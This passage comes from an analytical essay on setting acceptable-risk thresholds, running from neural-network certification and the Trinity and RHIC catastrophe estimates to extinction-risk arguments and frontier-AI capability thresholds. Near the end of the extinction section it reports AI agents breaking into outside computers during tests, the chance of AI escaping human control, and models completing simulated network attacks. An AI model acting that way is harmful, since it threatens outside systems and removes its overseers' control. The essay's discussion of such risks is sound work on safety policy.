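Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a network that detects pedestrians for an automatic braking system. They adopt aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ per operating hour and divide it among three causes of failure: glare, scratches on the lens, and electrical noise in the camera. The failure probability for each cause counts in proportion to how often the car meets it:

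$$\omega_1 P_1 + \omega_2 P_2 + \omega_3 P_3 \leq \delta$$

Here $P_i$ is the failure probability under cause $i$, and $\omega_i$ is the share of operating time in which that cause is present. Suppose glare is present 1% of the time, scratches 0.1%, and noise always. The regulator could allow a failure probability of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ under glare, $3 \times 10^{-7}$ with scratches and $4 \times 10^{-10}$ from noise, which add up to $10^{-9}$ when each is multiplied by its share of operating time. Engineers then have a clear target for each cause, much as the Concorde officials gave each failure condition its own share of the allowed risk.

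But the sum includes only the causes someone listed. It leaves out a pedestrian in an unusual costume, for example. It also treats glare and scratches separately, even though glare on a scratched lens may be worse than either alone.

The units don't match either. The limit is on failures per hour, but RoMA and gRoMA measure failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the network fails on one image in a billion and each failure makes the whole system fail, the system fails about once every 9,300 hours, which is 108,000 times as often as the limit allows.

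The true rate of dangerous failures could be much lower, since pedestrians are in the car's path only some of the time and the system may get several images of each one. A failure that required missing ten images in a row would be extraordinarily rare if the misses were independent, but they are not, because glare that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide the same person in the next. A regulator would need a model of how image errors lead to missed braking before comparing the test result with $\delta$.

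Levy and Perl describe the case study as a structured proof of concept that produces "a concrete, auditable certificate". It sets out the steps for producing one, but it reports no test images, measured failure probability or comparison with a real braking system's record, so it gives no evidence that any network could meet the requirements for a certificate. They say that full validation would require tests on a real deployed system and repeated certification after software updates.

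### Possible repairs

Where the normal curve doesn't fit, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the conditions until it does and stating which conditions the certificate excludes. Stating the exclusions is honest, but narrowing the conditions after a test conflicts with their requirement that an authority fix them beforehand. A developer whose network fails the statistical test in heavy rain could ask for a certificate covering only dry weather. The car would then have to recognise rain and stop driving, because the certificate would give no assurance in rain. Levy and Perl do recommend a monitor that detects when conditions leave the certified range and brings the vehicle to a safe stop, but the monitor can also fail, so it needs its own threshold.

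They also suggest checking every possible input, which works only for very small problems, and further research into statistical methods that don't assume a normal curve. Such a method already exists for moderate thresholds. A tester can count failures directly and calculate an exact bound on the failure probability. To show with 99% confidence that this probability is at most 1 in 10,000, a network has to pass about 46,000 independent trials without a failure. The test takes little compute and requires no access to the network's internals.

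This change would keep the best part of the proposal. An authority would still fix $\delta$ and the conditions in public before testing, and an independent laboratory could still repeat the test and overturn a certificate. Levy and Perl could also include unaltered images that the network gets wrong, and use a stated model of how often the car meets pedestrians to convert the result into failures per hour. A certificate for 1 in 10,000 pedestrians would sound less impressive than one for $10^{-9}$ per hour, but the evidence could support it.

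A network that misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wouldn't be safe enough for a car that relied on it alone. If the car had to brake for a pedestrian once every ten hours, it would fail to do so about once in 100,000 hours. The car would need radar or another sensor to catch most of those misses, and the manufacturer would have to show that darkness, fog or a shared program doesn't disable both the network and the other sensor.

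### Machine learning in aircraft

Aviation, from which Levy and Perl borrowed their threshold, has been slow to decide how to certify neural networks. In 2021 Delseny and colleagues concluded that existing standards, including DO-178C for aircraft software, did not properly address the new kinds of error that machine learning introduces. The standards bodies SAE, in America, and EUROCAE, in Europe, set up a joint effort to write a standard that would, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. In 2024 EASA published guidance on machine learning that assists pilots and other staff or works alongside them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed provisions.

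This work mostly concerns how engineers choose the training data, document the network's purpose and check its behaviour. Levy and Perl complain that nearly all current AI standards likewise address the development process, and want standards that specify a measurable result. Aviation's focus on process has some justification, since DO-178C also avoids assigning a failure probability to software. But developers expect a neural network, unlike ordinary software, to be wrong on some share of normal inputs, even when they have built it without mistakes.

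Delseny and colleagues therefore suggest that a network's specification should include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware specification would, so that an aircraft designer could plan for the errors. One method they describe is to surround the network with simpler programs that check whether its inputs and outputs are reasonable. If the checks find a problem, control passes to a conventional program that performs less well but is easier to certify.

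Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours. If the checks catch 999 of every 1,000 such commands, one gets through every million hours, which is still a thousand times more often than aviation allows for a catastrophic failure. To meet that limit, the checks could miss only one dangerous command in a million. A tester could show this at 95% confidence with about 3 million simulated commands, provided those commands resemble the mistakes the network will make in flight.

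## Thresholds for technologies that could end humanity

Regulators can usually learn from accidents. The FAA revised its guidance after the 737 MAX crashes, and reactor operators made changes after Fukushima. This would be impossible after an accident that killed everyone, so the threshold for a technology that could cause one has to be right before the first failure. Physicists faced this problem with the first atomic bomb and with a particle collider, and people now use many of the same arguments in the debate over AI.

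### The Trinity test

In 1942, a small group of physicists was discussing the atomic bomb at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb started this reaction, and the reaction produced heat faster than the air lost it, the fire might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalled looking into the problem and finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

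Teller, Emil Konopinski and a colleague later worked through the details and wrote up the result in 1946, a year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that air at any temperature would lose more energy as radiation than the reactions produced. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the more dangerous value. They still thought further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

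Their result was a safety margin rather than a probability. An engineer can likewise calculate that a bridge will carry three times its expected load without knowing how likely it is to collapse.

The writer Pearl Buck reported a probability in 1959, after interviewing Compton for a magazine. According to her article, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation put the chance slightly lower. Later writers have often miscopied the figure. Horgan and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

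Bethe denied that the figure meant anything. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was impossible. When the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent asked him about it through an intermediary in 2000, he suggested instead that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" (Kent 2003, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*). Kent agrees that no meaningful calculation could have produced it. But Compton seems never to have corrected the article, although it made him look willing to gamble with everyone's lives. Kent infers that Compton did say it, and that he thought a risk of about three in a million was borderline acceptable. That seems the most likely explanation, and it would make the limit one man's opinion, which he may have formed long after the test.

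According to the article, Compton also said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. This is hard to reconcile with accepting any chance at all, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means about 7,000 expected deaths. An average day of the Second World War killed more people than that, so someone who counted only the living, and thought the bomb would shorten the war, could defend Compton's limit. The limit is much harder to defend if the loss includes everyone who would have been born later.

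### The RHIC collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it consumed the Earth.

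Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a limit on this risk in astronomical evidence. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet made by a fast particle hitting the stationary Moon would fly off at great speed and probably break up, while one made by two colliding beams might come out almost at rest. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that meet head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and destroy them, probably in explosions that resembled supernovae. Astronomers see so few supernovae that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below about $10^{-19}$ per collision. The collider would produce about $2 \times 10^{10}$ collisions a year for ten years, which gives

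$$10^{-19} \times 2 \times 10^{10} \times 10 = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

or 1 in 50 million for the whole experiment. Dar and colleagues called this bound "safe and stringent" and said that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. As Kent points out, that doesn't follow. Over 500 million years the bound allows one dangerous strangelet on average, and so a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

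Brookhaven's reviewers made a similar mistake. In the first version of their report, they wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. In the revised version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explicitly decline to decide what probability would be acceptable. According to Kent, the revised bounds run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on assumptions about how strangelets behave.

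Jaffe and colleagues relied more on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small strangelets to survive, the stable form to have a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make it. They considered each of these unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to believe the last. They also noted a gap in the supernova argument. A strangelet that decayed after a tiny fraction of a second might last long enough to cause a catastrophe on Earth but not long enough to reach a star, in which case the supernova record would provide no evidence about the collider's safety.

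### Kent's objection

Kent argued that a bound of 1 in 50 million, even if correct, could not by itself justify the collider experiment. With 6 billion people alive, the bound allows $2 \times 10^{-8} \times 6 \times 10^{9} = 120$ expected deaths, and he thought it clear that no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that because society is averse to risk, a small chance of losing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives.

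De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The risk to any one person was tiny, about the same as an American's yearly risk of being killed by a shark, but Kent was concerned about societal risk.

The better reply to Kent is that the 120 deaths are an upper bound. The supernova evidence could not rule out a risk that large, but nobody had estimated it to be so large, and Kent accepted that it might well be zero. He claimed only, and correctly, that the bound was not reassuring enough by itself.

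Keeping expected deaths below one would require a probability below about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ for the whole experiment. Kent then derived a stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste. Operators of disposal sites had to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill perhaps five people. The same number of expected deaths, applied to the whole population, gives

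$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 5}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15} \text{ a year}$$

This still gives no weight to future generations. Kent supposed that 10 billion people could be alive at any time during the billion years the Earth has left, each living for 100 years. That makes $10^{17}$ future lives, about ten million times the present population. Counting them lowers the limit to $10^{-22}$ a year.

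These figures depend heavily on the policy Kent chose for comparison. The waste rules were unusually strict, and operators could stop looking for improvements once the risk was down to one in a million. The rules' absolute limit was ten times higher. At Canvey Island, HSE's assessors put the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 a year, which is 0.3 expected casualties a year. Scaling up that figure in the same way would give a permitted extinction risk of $5 \times 10^{-11}$ a year, about 50,000 times Kent's limit.

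It is also hard to see how anyone could show that an experiment met either of Kent's limits. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), he had already called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. If a safety argument has that chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the possibility of error alone contributes a $10^{-9}$ chance of disaster, a million times the limit of $10^{-15}$. Kent wanted a separate group of scientists to look for flaws, which would help, but no group is reliable enough to reduce that risk by a factor of a million.

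Some people at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed a looser standard called the asteroid test. The probability of a large asteroid wiping out humanity is roughly $10^{-9}$ a year, so perhaps an experiment is acceptable if it adds less risk than that. Kent objects that one danger doesn't justify another. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

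The test also becomes very lax if it covers man-made dangers. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. That is about 1 in 3,000 a year, so a new technology could be 300,000 times as dangerous as the asteroids and still pass.

### Russell's argument from meltdowns

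The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a limit on the risk from AI by comparing it with nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Whitworth quotes him as reasoning that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

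Official limits don't support the premise. The American working limit for core damage is a thousand times looser than Russell's figure, and even the stricter national limits are a hundred times looser. If Russell's second step started from the American limit, it would permit an extinction risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year.

But the second step is much too lenient. Russell makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. Suppose the average meltdown would kill 10,000 people, which is a high estimate. Extinction would kill 8 billion, or 800,000 times as many. Dividing the American limit by 800,000 gives about $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$ a year, which is 8 to 80 times stricter than Russell's range. This error is larger than the first and in the opposite direction, so his conclusion doesn't overstate how strict the limit should be, at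 least if every death counts equally.

His multiplier is harder to follow. It fits a risk of about 0.1% a year, such as a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century. Many people who put the chance at 10% or more expect the danger much sooner, which would make the multiplier larger.

### One expected death a year

A regulator could skip the comparison with reactors and simply allow one expected death a year. With 8 billion people alive, the limit is

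$$\frac{1}{8 \times 10^{9}} = 1.25 \times 10^{-10} \text{ a year}$$

This threshold is easy to explain and close to the figure derived from the American reactor limit. Choosing a single expected death is still arbitrary. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and hardly anyone proposes to ban cars. Allowing AI the same number of expected deaths would permit a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 6,700, or about 1.5% over a century. Few people would accept that, even though the expected deaths are equal. The obvious reason is that road accidents don't threaten humanity's survival.

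Limits on individual risk are even less suitable here. HSE considers a one-in-a-million annual risk of death broadly acceptable for an individual. If everyone on Earth faced that risk from a single source that would kill them all at once, expected deaths would be 8,000 a year.

### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the risk before they build a superintelligent system, one that surpasses humans at every intellectual task. He calls the probability that such a system escapes human control the "Compton constant". He proposed this in a paper, written with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Tegmark told The Guardian that his own calculations gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He hopes that if several companies arrive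 at similar figures, governments will agree on joint safety rules.

The name is unfortunate because Compton's figure probably didn't come from a calculation. More importantly, the comparison with Trinity fails because the physicists could use laws they had tested in other settings to compare the energy that burning nitrogen produced with the energy that hot air lost. There is no similar theory of when an AI system escapes control, so a calculated percentage depends mostly on the model behind it. Several companies that used the same model could agree with each other and all be wrong.

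Asking for the calculation may still be worthwhile, since a company has to write down its assumptions to produce one, and outsiders can then challenge them. But the Compton constant is the probability of losing control, so comparing it with a limit on extinction risk would first require an estimate of how often loss of control would lead to extinction.

### Growth against extinction

The discussion so far has considered the harm of extinction but not what people might gain from the technology. Economists who include the gains sometimes reach risk limits millions of times higher. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asks how long people should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use.

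In his simplest model, people weigh another year of growth against the chance of losing everything. If $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ the yearly risk and $v$ the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, they should stop when

$$v = \frac{g}{\delta} = \frac{0.10}{0.01} = 10$$

In the United States today, $v$ is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. How long people should continue depends on how fast $v$ rises. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, $v$ takes 40 years to reach 10, by which time consumption is 55 times higher and the total chance of extinction along the way is 33%. If every doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of about 4%.

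A modest change in how much people value a second car or a larger house cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of eight. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would cure diseases as well as raise incomes, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money does.

The simplest model leaves out growth that doesn't come from AI. If consumption could grow by 2% a year without AI, people would be 55 times richer after 200 years with no chance of extinction from it, so a society that cared about its descendants might prefer to wait.

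### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a far higher figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The average person alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent system could halt ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lived for about 1,400 years on average. If $p$ is the chance that the system kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy as long as

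$$(1-p) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which holds for any $p$ below 97%. Russell, whom Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, quotes, accuses governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with every human being. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die.

The 97% comes from treating the choice as now or never. People lose much less by delaying the technology than by giving it up. Slightly less than 1% of the world's population dies each year, so the living lose a little under 1% of what they stand to gain by waiting a year. Even by this calculation, waiting more than a decade would be worthwhile if more research could cut the risk from 20% to 10%. Bostrom's fuller models also include safety research, and in many of them the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before fully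 deploying it.

The calculation also counts only people alive now, as Bostrom makes clear. Suppose we add Kent's future population of 10 billion people for a billion years, and assume they would live equally well without the system. People alive now would gain about $10^{13}$ years of life from the system, while extinction would destroy $10^{19}$. The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about one in a million. Someone who thinks future people would also benefit enormously from the system, and could get it in no other way, would accept a higher risk than this.

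The table sets these limits side by side. Some cover a year and others a single decision, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Basis | Highest acceptable probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Kent, with future lives | $10^{-22}$ a year |
| Kent, from radioactive-waste policy | $10^{-15}$ a year |
| One expected death a year | $1.25 \times 10^{-10}$ a year |
| Russell | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ a year |
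| Compton, according to Buck | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for one test |
| Jones, extra income soon loses its value | 4% over 4.5 years |
| Jones, extra income keeps more of its value | 33% over 40 years |
| Bostrom, now or never | 97% for one decision |

### Estimates in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems under control, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists this with earlier estimates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%) and Elon Musk (up to 20%). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a description that could include disasters most people survive.

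A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. That is at least a million times Russell's limit and more than 80 million times the limit of one expected death a year. It is also the yearly risk that Jones assumed, so under his model, people with Hubinger's beliefs should go ahead for between four and forty years if AI did deliver growth of 10% a year. Hubinger and Bostrom could therefore agree about the risk and still disagree about whether to take it.

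Other researchers think the figures are far too high. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that he would worry more about an escaped virus.

### Whether the estimates mean anything

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. The percentages are not frequencies, since there is no record of superintelligent systems from which to count catastrophes. Axios reports that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that too many thinkers on the subject fit every event into a story they have told for over a decade. If he is right, their estimates may depend more on that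 story than on the evidence.

A related complaint is that the size of the disaster distorts the argument. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction is weighed against anything else, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable, although a disaster's severity is little evidence of its probability. For example, hardly anyone can tell a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction from no chance, but with Kent's $10^{17}$ future lives at stake, it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths.

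Russell argues that developers should have to prove their systems safe. He compares superintelligent AI to an aircraft that the whole world boards and that never lands, and he wants governments to license AI as they license aviation and medicine. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether 10% is a scientific estimate of extinction risk. A manufacturer could not get an airliner certified by arguing that nobody knows how to calculate its chance of crashing. Similarly, a developer can't claim that the probability of extinction is below 1 in a billion if such probabilities are meaningless.

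The risk also stays above Russell's limit if a regulator doubts the high estimates. Suppose a regulator is 99.9% sure that AI poses no danger of extinction and gives Hubinger a 0.1% chance of being right. The overall risk is still at least 1 in 10,000 over ten years, or about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a thousand times the looser end of Russell's range.

A regulator who applied this reasoning to every fear would ban too many technologies. Someone could claim a 10% chance that a new fertiliser will end the world, and a regulator who gave the claim a 0.1% chance of being right would have to ban the fertiliser. The burden of proof should therefore depend on whether someone can describe a specific way the disaster could happen that survives a first inspection. Teller's question about nitrogen passed that test, and the physicists then had to answer it. I think the fear about AI passes too,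 because developers have already seen AI agents break into outside computers. However, nobody has an equation that could settle how far such behaviour might go.

Breakthrough Journal disputes how much those incidents prove. They happened in tests designed to find the systems' limits, and in the best-known case the developer had switched off its standard safeguards. The journal also argues that extinction is the wrong standard for AI safety. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study, which found that a nuclear war started with the help of AI might kill billions of people but would not cause extinction, because there are too few usable warheads. A certifier who limited only the probability of extinction could approve a system that was likely to start such a war.

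## Risk thresholds for the most capable AI models

The companies that build the most capable AI models rarely state what probability of disaster they would accept. Most of their safety policies instead describe abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help, and commit the company to stronger safeguards for any model that has them. Some researchers want companies to start from an acceptable probability of harm, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, and use it to determine which abilities are too dangerous. The main difficulty is estimating what people will do with a model.

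### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, the limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $1 billion of damage by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as whether it can carry out such an attack in a test. Koessler and colleagues, who draw this distinction, regard capabilities as the basic source of the risk, because many of them can serve both good and bad purposes.

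A developer can apply a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk from a finished model and releasing the model only if the estimate is below the threshold. It can also apply the threshold indirectly, by working out beforehand which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down. The developer then only has to test the model's capabilities and the safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on core damage as a proxy for limits on risk to the public.

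For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because capabilities are easier to assess than risks. A tester can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds, but estimating the chance that somebody will use the model to shut down a power grid requires assumptions about criminals, the grid's defences and luck. If such estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should play a more direct part in decisions.

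Using a risk threshold indirectly, to choose a capability threshold, still requires an uncertain estimate of risk. But the developer can make that estimate before it has spent heavily on a model and wants to sell it, and outsiders have time to criticise the estimate.

A company that sets a capability threshold without estimating the risk still accepts some risk. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The post is about the work of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety policies. In the argument, one person says a certain misuse of the model could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable, because doing nothing seems at least as risky. A 5% chance of a million deaths is 50,000 expected deaths. Testing the model could not settle whether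 that is acceptable, and the two people would never have found their real disagreement by discussing only test scores.

### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, set out how a developer could derive capability thresholds from a number. Their method has five steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing $500 million in damage.
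2. Describe step by step how the model could lead to that harm, and estimate the probability of each step.
3. Use the estimates to choose a pair of thresholds. One is a level of capability, usually a test score, and the other is how well the safeguards must work once the model reaches that level.
4. Test the model repeatedly, both in training and after release. If it reaches the capability threshold, check that the safeguards meet theirs.
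5. If they don't, stop development until they do.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order in ordinary risk management, where an organisation decides during planning how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable, before it analyses any particular risk.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of a capability threshold paired with a safeguard threshold. If a model solves 60% of the tasks in Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises, the developer must protect it from theft to "security level 3" to keep the risk within the tolerance in step 1. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third.

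A biological weapon shows how the calculation might work. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempts a year, $N$, by the chance that each succeeds, $P$, and the harm from a success, $h$. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI:

$$\text{added harm} = N_{\text{AI}} P_{\text{AI}} h_{\text{AI}} - N_0 P_0 h_0$$

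All the following figures are invented. Suppose that without AI, 20 groups a year try to make and release a dangerous virus, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a successful attack kills 50,000 people on average. That is 100 expected deaths a year. An unprotected model, A, encourages ten more groups to try and raises each group's chance to 4 in 10,000. Expected deaths rise to

$$30 \times 0.0004 \times 50{,}000 = 600$$

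so the model adds 500 a year. If the developer's tolerance is 5 added deaths a year, the safeguards must prevent 99% of the added harm. Assuming that the harm is proportional to the share of would-be attackers who get useful help, at most 1% of them may get it. The table adds a stronger model, B.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Added deaths a year without safeguards | Largest share of attackers who may get help |
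|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | – | – |
| Model A | 30 | 4 in 10,000 | 500 | 1% |
| Model B | 50 | 20 in 10,000 | 4,900 | 0.1% |

The same calculation gives the capability threshold, the point at which a model without safeguards would add exactly 5 deaths. If the number of attempts stayed at 20, a model would reach this threshold by raising the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1.05 in 10,000. No test could detect a change that small, so the developer would have to choose a sign of danger that is easier to detect, such as the ability to correct a biologist's laboratory mistakes, and require safeguards as soon as a model showed it.

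The answer also depends heavily on the guesses. If a successful attack would kill 500,000 people instead of 50,000, Model A's safeguards can let through at most 0.1% of attackers. If it would kill 5,000, they can let through up to 10%. Anterola and colleagues applied their method to real biological risks and concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number.

Even a firm target of 1% would be hard to verify. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 testers would have to try to get the model's help and all fail. The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attackers' attempts aren't, because one who finds a way past the safeguards can tell the rest.

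Setting the risk tolerance requires as much care as deriving thresholds from it. Campos and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't yet quantify severity could define the tolerance by a scenario instead, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If five developers each reached that limit independently, the chance of at least one such attack would be 41% per year. Like a limit on a single reactor, a tolerance for each developer doesn't limit the combined risk, which grows with the number of developers.

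### Estimating the risk of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a better test of the method, because they happen constantly and leave records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage. They then estimated how these figures would change if the attackers had an AI model with a given test score. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one kind of attack, and language models imitating experts generated estimates for all nine kinds.

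In seven of the nine cases, the AI available at the time raised the estimated risk. The experts' probability estimates were fairly close together, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more. This is a problem for setting a threshold, because expected harm depends just as much on those quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that other experts can see where they disagree. That is a good reason to make a rough estimate, even if nobody should rely on it yet.

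Anterola and colleagues calculate how far a developer would have to restrict a model that can carry out a complete attack on a company's network. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be if anyone could use the model. This implies that unrestricted access would add about $67 billion a year in harm. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves, and they call the percentage illustrative.

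The calculation does show how risk depends on who can use a model, which a capability threshold leaves out. A model has the same capabilities whether a few hundred vetted security engineers use it or anyone can download it, but the risk is very different. A certifier who looks only at the test score would treat the two releases alike.

Anterola and colleagues propose a practical capability threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Under it, a model would need stronger safeguards once it can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

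Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, and a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. To stop one lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require a statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't help, because a single success always puts that bound above zero. Success also depends on how much text the model may process during an attempt, so they rightly want the rule to fix that amount, although a criminal can pay for more.

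Test scores also go out of date. In their example, Campos and colleagues set the capability threshold at 60% on Cybench. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, the best result was about 93%, so the test could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

### Missing records and hostile users

Experts from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed numerical risk thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's summary lists two main obstacles to setting them. AI models are new and constantly changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to list the ways they might cause harm. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

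The reply is good but limited. SaferAI's post similarly says that early estimates of nuclear risk were poor, but that producing them forced experts to publish their methods and helped them find ways reactors could fail. But reactor analysts could start from the failure rates of pumps and valves, which other industries had used for decades. An AI developer has no comparable record of how often people with access to a capable assistant decide to make a weapon.

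The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also objects in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that AI could fail in ways nobody has seen before and that its interactions with society are hard to model. The Forum accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly connected to harm, but favours capability thresholds as a compromise until better estimates exist.

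The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that aviation's methods deal mainly with accidents, while AI developers also have to consider people who cause harm on purpose. Engineers can measure how fast a pipe corrodes, but a criminal stopped by one safeguard will look for a way round it. The number of criminals may also rise because the model is available. A risk estimate made before release may therefore be wrong soon afterwards, even if the model hasn't changed.

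These objections are strong reasons not to certify a model based on a calculated risk of, say, $10^{-6}$ a year, but weaker reasons to use capability thresholds instead. If nobody can estimate how much harm a capability would lead to, nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high or too low, or whether the safeguards it triggers are sufficient. Capability thresholds do have the advantage that independent testers can check whether a model has crossed them.

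Participants at the Paris discussion also warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgements behind it, as the Delta Committee's flood standard did. But a verbal threshold hides them too, and outsiders have more trouble noticing when a company relaxes it.

### What companies have adopted

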